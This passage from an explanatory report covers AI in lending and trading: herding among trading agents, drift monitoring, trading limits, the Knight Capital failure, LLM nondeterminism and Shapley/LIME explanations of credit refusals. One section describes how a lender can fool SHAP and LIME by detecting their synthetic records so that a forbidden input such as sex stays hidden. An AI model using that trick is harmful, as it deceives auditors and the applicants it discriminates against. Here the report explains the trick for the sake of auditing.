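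Evidence on herding, where traders copy one another or react alike, is mixed. The Q-learning investors all withdrew from healthy funds, although they did not share a vendor or communicate with each other. The LLM investors in the same experiment all stayed in healthy funds but struggled to coordinate when the assets were middling. Aldridge notes that high-frequency traders amplified the 2010 Flash Crash but did not trigger it. LLM agents have had no comparable episode because few firms let them trade. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) considers their use in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

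I suspect shared rules are a more likely cause of herding than shared opinions. If all ten funds in the earlier example sell once the price has fallen 4%, and each sale lowers it by only one more percentage point, the total fall is 14%. This happens even if the funds' models come from ten different vendors and differ in every other respect.

### What the authorities plan

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that such tests are valuable but did not commit the Bank to a dedicated one. She described scenario analysis, cyber testing and simulations of herding instead.

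The simulations have since become *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put LLM and rule-based portfolio managers in the same simulated market to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. In a speech that month, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden warned that agents that respond alike could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is also considering market-wide emergency stops. Jonathan Hall of the FPC has also warned of a threat to liquidity and a risk of collusion, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

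The Bank of England's larger exercises include AI mostly as a source of shocks from outside the models. Its current system-wide exercise covers private markets. The exercise examines how banks and other financial firms would respond to a shock, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next exercise, but as of October the Bank had not made a decision. A test planned for 2027 will include threats from frontier AI, which Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes as cyber incidents and disruption.

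None of these exercises appears to test what happens when many firms' credit or trading models are wrong at once. Such a test would be difficult to run in the usual way, where managers tell the Bank what their firms would do in a crisis. A manager whose agents make the decisions may not know without running them through the scenario.

International bodies have so far offered guidance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, consulted in June on 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI. They include managing models' performance and assessing their risks, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB planned to publish a final version later in the year. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) recommended that regulators and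 exchanges review their circuit breakers and margin requirements in case AI-driven trading causes sudden crashes.

Guidance for individual firms can't fully deal with herding, because every agent may be doing what its owner intended. A fund that sells when it reaches its loss limit is protecting its clients, but the harm comes from ten funds doing so at once. Breeden suggested that the Bank's simulations could explore how to build public policy goals into agents' objective functions. A fund that sold more slowly to protect the market would probably get a worse price for its clients, unless its rivals did the same.

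## Detecting erratic behaviour in live use

Problems with a model in live use take far longer to notice in credit than in trading. A lender that grants 100 loans with an average probability of default of 5% must wait 12 months to compare the actual defaults with the expected five (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). A faulty trading system, by contrast, can lose millions of dollars in a minute. Lenders therefore look for early signs of trouble, while trading firms rely on limits that take effect before anyone knows what is wrong.

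### Drift in a credit model

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in their relation to outcomes, that can make the model wrong. The most common check is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands by PD and compares the share in each band now (actual) with the share when it built the model (expected):

PSI = sum over bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

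Suppose our bank chose four bands that each held a quarter of applicants at launch.

| Band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest PDs | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest PDs | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial change. Our bank's PSI of 0.23 therefore counts as a small change, even though the riskiest band has grown from a quarter to two-fifths of applicants.

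These thresholds are conventions that do not depend on the number of applicants or bands. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. With ten bands and 100 applicants, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, even a PSI of 0.002 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

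Replacing the marks with a significance test creates the opposite problem, because the test can flag changes that few lenders would care about. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. The researchers suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. For our bank it is 10 + 20 + 25 + 25, or 80%, so a fifth of applicants have moved to other bands. The overlap also works when an empty band makes the PSI infinite.

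The PSI does not depend on the direction of the change. If the four bands have PDs of 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the shift in the table raises the average PD from 7.5% to 9.8%. The reverse shift, with 40% of applicants in the safest band, would lower the average to 5.2% and give the same PSI. Changes in two inputs can also cancel out in the PD, so banks calculate the PSI for each input as well.

PSI can be high even when borrowers have not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that runs a credit check on the whole population for marketing purposes. This adds an enquiry to everyone's record, so a model that counts enquiries rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. PSI can also stay low while the same kinds of people begin to default more often, as could have happened when payment relief ended after 2020.

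### Earlier signs, and a second model

A bank can use early arrears to spot problems with a credit model sooner than it could from defaults. Suppose it expects 1% of new loans to be 30 days late after three months. Out of 2,000 loans, it would expect 20 late ones, give or take four or five, so 35 would be a clear warning about nine months before the defaults are complete. The warning depends on a stable link between early arrears and default, and a payment holiday can break that link.

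Loan officers' overrides can give a warning before the first payment is due, but Das and Ghoshal point out in the Hindustan Times that a very low override rate may mean either that the model is excellent or that officers have stopped questioning it. Das and Ghoshal recommend looking for several signs together, such as an unexplained change in approval rates alongside weaker ranking and more overrides.

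A challenger is a second model that scores the same applications as the bank's main model, often called the champion, but doesn't decide them. Our bank could use the old logistic regression it kept as a fallback, or a version of the trees retrained on newer loans. If the two models usually disagree on 6% of applicants and the figure rises to 15%, the bank can examine the specific cases where they disagree.

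If a challenger model never decides any applications, the bank can't learn how applicants that only the challenger would approve would repay. The bank can find out by letting the challenger decide a random share of applications, but the comparison takes many loans. If 3% of one model's loans default and 4.5% of the other's, 1,000 loans from each would give an expected gap of 15 defaults, with a standard error of about 8.5. With 2,000 loans from each, the gap would be about two and a half standard errors.

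### Limits and emergency stops in trading

A trading firm can place software between its model and the exchange that checks every order and blocks any that breaks a limit.

| Limit | Typical fault it catches | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Order size and price | An error in units or a misplaced decimal point | 5,000 shares, within 5% of the market price |
| Order rate | A program stuck in a loop | 50 orders a second |
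| Position | Many small orders that add up | $2 million |
| Loss | Steady losses within the other limits | $200,000 a day |

The position limit has to include orders that have not yet been filled. A system that holds $1.5 million of shares and has another $1 million on order is within a $2 million limit now but could exceed it within a second.

Fixed limits have to allow for the busiest legitimate day, so they are loose on an ordinary one. Anomaly detection flags activity that is unusual for the system at that time. If an algorithm averages 40 orders a minute at midday, with a standard deviation of 10, then a minute with 90 orders is five standard deviations above the mean. But orders come in bursts, so extreme minutes are far more common than a normal distribution implies, and staff soon learn to ignore frequent false alarms. Comparing the order rate with the volume of the whole market removes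 some of them. Other checks need no statistics. For example, a firm can confirm that an algorithm instructed to buy 10,000 shares never buys more.

The emergency stop, or kill switch, blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting, but it leaves the firm's existing positions open. A market maker that stops while holding $2 million of shares is still exposed to a fall in price, and a fund that stops halfway through a hedge may carry more risk than before it began hedging. The firm therefore has to decide in advance who will close the positions and how.

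### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented failure of these controls occurred at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg, a function of its order router, but leaves the code on its servers |
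| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order, and doesn't retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new router code in stages, and a technician misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends the first of 97 emails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens |
| About 45 minutes of trading | The router turns 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks |

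The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new function on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had a counter to track how much of a customer's order it had filled, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million for each minute of trading.

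Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, raised no automatic alarms and didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. A simple comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it would have helped, since each customer order led to about 19,000 trades on average.

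The staff saw the positions growing but did not know the cause, and had no procedure for disconnecting the router. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. That left Power Peg running on all eight and made the problem worse.

This was a software deployment error, not a fault in what a model had learned. Better training data or a longer backtest would not have prevented it, but the SEC thought a check by a second technician could have. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, quoted prices from it when the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure, according to the SEC (2013).

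### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

A model can also change because someone alters it on purpose. In January 2025 the SEC alleged that the hedge fund manager Two Sigma waited four years to fix vulnerabilities its employees had noticed in its investment models. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and had repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

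That September, federal prosecutors charged a former modeller at the firm with fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that he obtained approval for his models and then secretly changed their parameters between 2021 and 2023, and that he tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. He was paid about $23 million for one year. These remain allegations, and he was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

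Profit and loss would have been a poor way to detect such changes, because an altered model can still make money. Stempel reported for Reuters that employees became suspicious in 2023 when the modeller's forecasts correlated more closely than expected with those of other models. A forecast that resembles the others adds little for a firm that combines many models.

Two easy checks would catch most changes made to a model after its approval. The firm can compute a hash (a short code) from the approved parameter file and compare it with the live file's hash every day, since changing even one digit changes the hash. It can also run the live model on a fixed set of old inputs and compare the answers with those from the day of approval. Neither check works if the person who changes the model can also change the stored hash or answers.

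### Faults in live LLM agents

There seems to be no official account of a large trading loss caused by a learning system that is nearly as detailed as the Knight order. The closest public record is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, the operator's account of its two fleets of trading agents. Nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

One fault in the second fleet was an ordinary software failure. The agents were supposed to open each position with an automatic order to close it if the price moved too far. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without one. An alarm for open positions that lacked such an order would have found all 24.

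Another fault occurs only in systems that keep notes in plain language. A user deleted an agent's strategy, but the agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under the old text and was still citing it three weeks later. An order limit would not have stopped this, because each order could be normal in size. To detect it, the operator would have had to compare the agent's stated reasons with its current instructions.

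On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the first fleet's 3,454 active accounts bought the same cryptocurrency within an hour. The problem was visible only across accounts, and limits on each account would not have stopped any of these purchases. An operator of many agents therefore also needs a limit on their combined orders.

### When identical runs differ

Rerunning a model on old inputs is a good test only if an unchanged model gives the same answers each time, and LLMs often do not. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives each possible token a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Fixing the random seed lets a second run repeat the same draws.

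Neither setting controls the arithmetic that produces the probabilities. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. If "buy" and "hold" are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs at zero temperature.

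*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied across different chips and batch sizes, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. An applicant whom the model scores as borderline is therefore more likely to get a different answer on a second run than an obviously good one.

Some models don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this restriction in GPT-5, and *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a medical study, found that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting on Amazon's cloud service. Where a seed is available, the provider may promise only "(mostly) consistent output", a phrase that *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) quotes from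 OpenAI. The guidelines also recommend archiving the raw outputs, which lets an auditor see what the model wrote even if nobody can reproduce it.

A firm measures the variation by running each case several times and counting how often the results disagree. If a model approves an applicant in a fraction p of runs, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5.

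The results depend heavily on what counts as a disagreement. Khatchadourian and Franco required answers to match character for character. At zero temperature with fixed seeds, two small models gave identical answers in all 16 runs of each task, while a model with 120 billion parameters was consistent only 12.5% of the time. With only 16 runs, a perfect score is compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81%. The researchers conclude that larger models are less consistent, but they tested only five models, which also differed in maker and hosting. Both work at IBM, which makes one of the two small models.

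Comparing a model's decisions across repeated runs is more useful than comparing its wording. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same data three times and decided each time whether returns were predictable. For leading models, all three decisions matched in 70% to 85% of cases. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, they matched in 45% of cases when the data contained no real pattern and in 15% when the data contained a weak one. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, so 15% is no better than chance, though each group had only 20 cases.

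Small differences build up when an agent trades repeatedly, because each decision changes the portfolio it sees next. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 450 pairs of runs that began with the same prompt. The first responses were identical in 44.9% of pairs, and decisions matched across all 24 periods in 19.8%. Part of the later divergence came from the test itself, which filled orders differently in the two runs. In Wang's backtests, runs that differed only in seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

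Average scores can hide erratic behaviour. *QuantEval* (2026) ran three models three times on financial questions, and their average scores typically varied by less than half a percentage point. But a model can score 80% every time and still get different questions wrong on each run.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that the variation matters to a business only if it affects something the process depends on. The operator of the two live fleets replayed recorded market situations three times and forced the models to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen models in 90% to 95%, but the changes had no measurable cost. This is limited reassurance, because the models' choices were no better than chance to begin with, so switching between them would make no difference on average. In lending, the variation would be unfair even if it cost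 the bank nothing, since two people with identical applications could get different answers.

A bank can reduce the variation between runs by running the model several times on each applicant and taking the majority decision. If a model approves an applicant in 80% of runs, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, while two majority decisions, each based on five runs, disagree 11% of the time. Voting requires five times as many runs, and it doesn't reduce disagreement for an applicant whom the model approves in 50% of runs.

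Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, found that models trading directly gave inconsistent orders even at zero temperature, and often reversed a trade soon after making it. Telling the models to hold positions for a minimum period did not fully stop this. The researchers propose having the model write a trading strategy as code instead. A second run may produce different code, but the firm can test one version and use only that. With this approach, the agent can no longer respond to news that the code was not written to handle.

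### A changed model or a changed market

When results suddenly get worse, the firm needs to know whether the model or the market has changed, because restoring an earlier version helps only if the model has changed. It can start by replaying recent inputs through the approved version. If a boosted-tree model gives different probabilities of default from those in the log, the live system has been altered. An LLM's decisions can vary between runs on the same inputs, so the firm has to compare the rate of disagreement with the usual rate. If 15 of 100 decisions normally change on a rerun and 40 change now, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

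If the replay matches, the next thing to check is the data. A feed that starts reporting monthly instead of annual income would make a sound model refuse good applicants, as would the extra credit enquiries in the earlier example. If the data are also correct, a lender can combine the PSI with early arrears.

| Share of applicants in each band | Early arrears within each band | Likely explanation |
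|---|---|---|
| Steady | As expected | No sign of drift |
| Changed | As expected | Different applicants, whom the model still scores correctly |
| Steady | Higher | The same kinds of borrower have become riskier |
| Changed | Higher | A new kind of borrower the model misjudges, or a wider downturn |

A challenger model trained on newer loans helps with the last two rows. If it predicts the arrears well, retraining will probably solve the problem. If it fails too, the change may be too recent to show up in any available data.

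In trading, the firm can compare the model's result with what its market exposure would have earned. In Wang's median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. Suppose a model usually moves 0.9% for every 1% move in the market, and it loses 6% in a month when the market falls 5%. The market accounts for 4.5 points of the loss and the model's choices for the other 1.5. The uncertainty in Wang's yearly figures implies a standard error of about two points for a single month, so a 1.5-point loss is not evidence of a fault.

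In the second live fleet, groups of agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart, so the operator treats any smaller difference between groups as noise.

These comparisons take hours or days. A lender can keep lending with a tighter cutoff while it makes them, but a trading firm may have to stop trading before it investigates. Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders, and they misdiagnosed it and spread it from one server to eight.

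## Explaining scores and trades

Replaying old inputs can show that a model has changed, but not why it refused a particular applicant or bought a particular share. An analyst can work out the reasons from a logistic regression's weights, but for boosted trees and neural networks, lenders apply a separate explanation method to the finished model. US lenders need these reasons because the law requires them to tell applicants why they were turned down.

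### Dividing a score among its inputs

The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. In credit, the inputs are the team, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S of inputs other than i. The term v(S) is the score of a made-up record that takes the inputs in S from the applicant and the rest from the reference. In practice, the analyst starts with the reference's record and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves when input i switches. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders.

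Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, high card use (H) and a missed payment in the past year (M):

z = −3.5 + 0.6H + 0.8M + 1.0 × H × M

The PD follows from z as in the earlier regressions. The last term is an interaction, which adds risk only when the borrower has both problems. The applicant has both, so z is −1.1 and the PD is 25%, well above the 11.8% cutoff. The reference applicant has neither, so z is −3.5 and the PD is 2.9%. This leaves a gap of 2.4 in z to divide.

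| Order of switching | Added by high card use | Added by the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Missed payment first | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The two contributions add up to the whole gap, with the interaction split equally between the two inputs. The missed payment contributes slightly more than the other input, so it is the main reason for the refusal.

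The number of combinations grows from four with two inputs to more than a million with 20, so most lenders estimate the values with software called SHAP. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, scores them with the model and fits a small linear regression to the results. The regression's weights serve as the explanation.

### Which applicant to compare with

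The lender must choose a reference applicant, and that choice can change the stated reason for a refusal. This table uses the same model to compare one refused applicant with three reference applicants, all of whom the lender would approve.

| Reference applicant | Reference's PD | Due to high card use | Due to the missed payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 2.9% | 1.1 | 1.3 | Missed payment |
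| Missed payment only | 6.3% | 1.6 | 0 | High card use |
| High card use only | 5.2% | 0 | 1.8 | Missed payment |

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how much the leading reason for a refusal depends on the comparison group. They first compared each refused applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. When they switched to the narrow passes whose records most resembled the applicant's, the leading reason changed for 32% of refusals. Removing the model's errors, by replacing its scores with the true risks known in the simulation, changed it for only about 7%.

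In the most extreme case found, the applicant had recent serious arrears and was using 53% of their card limit. Compared with the broad sample, which also used 53% on average, the applicant's card debt contributed almost nothing and arrears ranked first. Card debt ranked first when the comparison was with more similar people, who all had arrears too but used only 27% of their limits.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing applicants with a reference close to the approval cutoff, because applicants need to know where they fell short. Wells Fargo researchers proposed a method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that allows this, but their illustration uses someone at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. An applicant compared with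 such a strong record may be given reasons that apply equally to many people the lender approved.

Even with a good reference, a notice based on Shapley values can leave out the most useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default (z in the formula above), but neither adds anything alone. Arrears add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The short history and the high card use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons would list arrears and enquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed problem. If the card figure was a mistake in the credit record, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

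### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an applicant's record that would turn a refusal into an approval. In the two-input example, changing either input is enough. The PD would be 6.3% without the high card use and 5.2% without the missed payment. The applicant can pay down the card but can't undo the missed payment, which is the main reason for the refusal by Shapley value.

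Formally, the method searches for a record x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), subject to PD(x′) ≤ cutoff

and someone has to define the distance. Take the earlier regression based on D, the percentage of income that goes on debt payments. An applicant who earns £2,500 a month and pays £1,500 has a D of 60% and needs to get below about 49.8%. Cutting the payments by £256 a month would do it, and so would earning £515 more. The first change is smaller in pounds, but it is no use to someone whose payments are fixed.

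A search without restrictions may return changes the borrower can't make, such as becoming younger or having opened an account ten years ago. Developers can mark some inputs as fixed, let others move in only one direction and cap the size of each change. Inputs that move together are still hard to handle. For example, someone who pays off a card with a personal loan improves one input and worsens another. A counterfactual describes the model rather than the borrower's finances, so a change that helps with approval can be bad for the borrower. Stretching a loan over more years would lower D and might win approval, but the borrower would pay more interest in total.

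### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research group, and researchers at Stanford ran the largest public test of these tools on credit models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used credit bureau records of about 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built four models to predict serious delinquency within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used 652.

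Seven vendors took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added free versions of SHAP and LIME. For 3,000 applicants with a probability of default above 10%, which the study treated as refusals, each tool had to pick the four inputs that did most to cause the refusal.

Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers tested the choices indirectly. In one test, they found other applicants who matched on the four inputs. If those inputs account for the refusal, the model should refuse most of the matches too. In the second test, they improved the four inputs and recalculated the PD. These are the average results for the two larger models.

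| How the tool chose the four inputs | Matching applicants the model would approve (lower is better) | Refusals reversed by improving the inputs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest pushes towards default | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME was barely better than a random choice. It did better on the logistic regression, where improving its chosen inputs reversed 16% of refusals, compared with 9% for SHAP. This is probably because LIME itself fits a straight line. Implementation also affected the results. Two of the SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contribution and ignored its direction, which can lead a tool to list one of the applicant's strengths as a reason for refusal. For these two tools, 15% to 24% of matching applicants would have been approved.

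The vendors also had to find changes that each applicant could realistically make within a year to get approved. For the logistic regression, one tool succeeded every time with four changes per person, but 52% of those changes were larger than any that real borrowers had made in a year. For XGBoost, the most successful tool got 98% of applicants approved by proposing an average of 235 changes each. The least successful proposed four and got 7% approved. With hundreds of inputs, each one has a small effect, so a few changes are rarely enough to get an applicant approved.

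Knowing which inputs cause a problem did not tell lenders how to fix it. Some vendors recommended dropping the inputs that contributed most to the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, but the resulting models were hardly fairer and clearly less accurate. Automated searches that accounted for fairness during training did better.

Blattner and colleagues reported the vendors' results anonymously, so a lender can't use the study to choose a product. The credit bureau also hid the names of some inputs, so nobody could test the plain-language reasons that applicants read. The study is still good evidence that some explanation tools work much better than others, and that a bank should test its own tool against random choices before relying on it.

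### Correlated inputs and conflicting answers

Many inputs in credit records overlap, and Shapley values divide their shared contribution among them. Suppose arrears account for 2.0 of the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, and card use accounts for 1.5, so arrears rank first. If the model instead has two nearly identical measures of arrears, each may get 1.0, and card use then ranks first although the applicant's risk is the same.

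The usual remedy is to group related inputs before dividing the score. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, card limit and the percentage used as a single block. This keeps their share of the score together and stops the method from testing impossible records, such as one with a balance of £900, a limit of £1,000 and 20% use. Grouping doesn't settle how to fill in the inputs that are left out, though. If their values are drawn from people similar to the applicant, an input the model never uses can be given part of the score because it is correlated with one the model does use. That is sensible for studying who defaults but misleading about what the model computed.

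Different tools also give different reasons for the same refusal. For the larger models in the FinRegLab study, any two tools shared an average of only 0.7 of their four inputs. Tools that used SHAP to find the inputs that most raised the predicted risk of default shared 1.8, and 2.3 after the researchers grouped inputs that described similar things. Supporters of explanation tools can fairly reply that much of the disagreement comes from tools that fail the accuracy tests, and that applicants receive only broad reasons such as "delinquency". However, broad categories also make two tools more likely to agree by chance.

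Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of an explanation's faithfulness to the model can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, an applicant might have a bankruptcy and very large debts, either of which is enough for a refusal. An explanation that lists only the bankruptcy passes a test that keeps only the listed inputs, because the model still refuses. It fails a test that removes only the listed inputs, because the debts alone still lead to a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its choice of test by the explanation's purpose.

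### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the applicant's record, so two runs can give different reasons for the same score. Fixing the random seed makes the reasons repeatable but no more accurate. Using more copies makes them depend less on chance.

Recent comparisons mostly favour SHAP over LIME. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, was sometimes close to a random baseline. DiCE is designed to offer several routes to approval, so some of its instability may be intended. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), SHAP and LIME both scored below 0.50, the study's threshold for high instability, on a neural network trained on home equity loan data. DeepLIFT, which works through the network's own layers, scored much higher, but a lender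 that uses boosted trees can't switch to it because trees have no such layers.

The stability of explanations also depends on the type of model. On German credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gave LIME's explanations a stability score of 0.79 for a random forest, which averages many separate trees, and 0.64 for LightGBM, which uses boosted trees.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept their ranks, while those in between changed rank a lot. A notice with four reasons may well include some of these less stable inputs. Some of this variation is legitimate, since equally accurate models can rely on different inputs and an explanation should reflect that. A lender could retrain its model several times and give only the reasons that keep appearing,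 though it would then be explaining a group of models, only one of which made the decision.

### Hiding a forbidden input

SHAP and LIME both test a model on made-up records, many of which look unlike any real person. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that an adversary can exploit these unrealistic records to fool both methods. For example, a lender that wants to refuse women and hide it can add a detector that recognises such records and sends them to a harmless second model based on income. Real applicants still go to the model that uses sex, but the explanations will mostly point to income.

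A dishonest lender may not need to change the model. If it compares each refused woman only with approved women, sex will have a Shapley value of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. The missed payment in the second row of the earlier table had a value of zero for the same reason.

Defenders can reply that these methods were meant to help honest developers, and that auditors have better ways to catch a cheat. An auditor with access to the model can choose the reference applicants, inspect the code for a detector, and run pairs of realistic applications that differ only in sex. None of this is possible if the lender supplies only the finished explanations. Requiring a simpler model would make a hidden detector easier to spot, but inputs such as shopping history could still stand in for sex.

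### Should lenders use only models that people can read?

The scorecard is the oldest readable credit model. It groups each input's values into categories and gives each category a weight of evidence, which is the natural log of the ratio of the share of defaulters who fall in the category to the share of repayers who do. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have high card use, that category's weight of evidence is ln(3), or 1.10. A regression then weights the inputs, and the lender adds up the resulting points.

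Additive models replace the categories with curves:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Plotting f₁ shows how the first input affects the score across that input's whole range. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft, learns such curves with boosted trees. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), this model gives the exact contribution of every input, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. Developers can add a few terms for pairs of inputs, like the interaction in our example. Another design, penalised logistic tree regression, feeds the results of small decision trees into a logistic regression.

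The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should use only models like these. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, she thinks explanations added afterwards fail too often to be trusted. The readable model's contributions are the calculation itself, so they can't misrepresent it. However, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites analysts who think that many after-the-fact methods can satisfy the US rules on giving reasons for refusal. Their strongest practical argument is accuracy, because a less accurate model turns away more people who would have repaid.

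Much therefore depends on how much accuracy a lender gives up by choosing a more interpretable model. In the FinRegLab study, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.871 and logistic regression 0.820, but XGBoost also had about 15 times as many inputs, which may explain part of the gap. A small neural network with the same 44 inputs as the regression had a lower AUC, 0.802. Vendors submitted six models of their own, with AUCs from 0.844 to 0.871. One used only 20 inputs and was designed to be easier to interpret. Even if it was the least accurate of the six, it closed almost half the gap between the regression and XGBoost.

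*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost. This fits the earlier finding that a regression on daily account data matched boosted trees, but Baesens and colleagues found that trees had a real advantage when defaults were plentiful. The evidence supports using a readable model by default and asking the lender to show what a more complex one would add, using its own data and putting equal effort into both models.

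A model can have a readable form and still be hard to explain. Nobody can take in an additive model with 652 curves, and a lender using a scorecard still needs a reference point to say where an applicant lost the most points. The dispute is partly about how many inputs a lender should use, which matters for any kind of model.

### Attributing a position to its signals

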